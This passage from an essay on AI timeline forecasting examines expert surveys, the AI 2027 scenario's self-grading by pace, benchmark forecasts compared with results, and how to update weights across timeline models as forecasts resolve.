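The definition used by the institute's panel comes from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score forecasts of AGI. The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the panel's median probability of this was 80%. That implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median is probably later. The 40% is approximate because medians taken across different people don't multiply exactly.

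The AI researchers' forecast of 2047 also comes from a mixture. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. It then averages the curves with equal weight and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. Because a gamma curve always approaches 100% over time, the method cannot represent a respondent's belief that the milestone might never happen.

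Surveys of this kind are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Only 17% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 took part, and those who expect AGI soon may have been more willing to reply.

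### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of TAI in 2050, but many people have also forecast events that were due by now. Some of these forecasts are too vague to score. The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that it comes without a definition. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

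The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by pace. A prediction has a pace of 1 if progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 if it was half as fast. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 0.65. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 0.75, but they considered that a worse measure.

The results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon progressed at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, which contained an error.

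Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a later range of 0.7 to 0.9 from the project. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion a year, far more than the $38 billion the scenario gave for the largest AI company at that point.

A pace below 1 doesn't mean that the forecasters were too optimistic, because the scenario was faster than their median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's contributors, explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, but the scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. Other contributors had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so events should fall behind it about four times out of five.

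Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to estimate a date. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The calculation only stretches the scenario's timetable. If the scenario is wrong about how much further AI has to go after coding is automated, nobody could detect that error from the grade for 2025, even if the grade is accurate.

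Most other forecasters predicted slower progress than *AI 2027* did, and they usually underestimated progress on benchmarks. Todd took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and compared its forecasts with results up to October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
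| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

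Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel had. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

These misses are correlated. Todd traces many of his own to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the previous year's faster trend would last. He often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. Underestimating the trend would make a forecaster too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once, so the table provides less evidence than its number of rows suggests. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer within range about a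 quarter of the time.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar correction within weeks. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

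Her January forecast may never be properly scored, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. She also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful, because a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks that several people could share. If that is mostly true, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and the difference between a one-month and a one-year horizon would matter little.

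### From a resolved forecast to an arrival date

The rule for updating weights works for any evidence to which each model assigned a probability. If one model gave a result a 30% chance and another gave it 5%, observing that result makes the first model six times as credible relative to the second as it was before. A median alone doesn't provide the probabilities this calculation needs. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed it. If they do, the researchers will look badly wrong, but we can't tell from their median how much probability they gave to 2026. Todd's forecast is easier to score because he gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Confirmation would make a rival who had given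 it 35% five times as credible relative to him as before.

Many timeline models can't be compared this way. Davidson's trials and the Poisson model imply no probability for a FrontierMath score or a time horizon, so even a spectacular result doesn't change their weights.

The AI Futures Project's simulation can be updated on new evidence, and its November 2026 revision was a large update. METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues kept only the existing simulation runs that matched this figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This method treats each run as a small model and gives a weight of zero to any that don't match. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a second estimate, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

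But even with the inputs that favoured the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of runs had shown a speed-up that large. The filtered forecast therefore depends on unusual combinations of inputs that nobody had examined closely. Filtering also can't find an explanation that none of the runs contains, and a probability this low is a reason to suspect the model itself. The team looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusions. The team's simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, don't depend on the filtering, though several use data from the same company. thezvi thinks the forecasters should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress.

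In a threshold model, a resolved forecast is evidence about the path of the growing quantity, but usually not about the level it must reach. For example, no result on METR's present tasks can show whether the right time-horizon threshold is 167 hours or 250,000 hours.

Evidence about thresholds would have to come from what AI does outside tests, which the forecasters predicted better. Todd reports that most of them, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath could therefore still have a good forecast for TAI, which is defined by its effects. But the lack of large effects so far is only weak evidence for late dates, because forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 don't require the economy to have changed much by 2026.
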